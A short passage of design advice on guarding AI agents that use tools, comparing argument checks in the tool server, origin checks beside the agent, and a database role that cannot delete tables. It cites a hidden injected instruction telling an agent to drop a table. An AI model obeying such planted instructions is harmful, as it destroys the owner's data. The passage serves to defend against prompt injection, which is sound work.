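An argument check usually works best in the tool server, which has the finished query or resolved path. An origin check has to run beside the agent because it needs the user's request and the earlier tool results, and the server receives only the value. If the owner rarely deletes tables, giving the agent a database role that can't delete them is simpler than either check. A hidden instruction to delete a table then fails, but the owner has to run `DROP TABLE` by hand.
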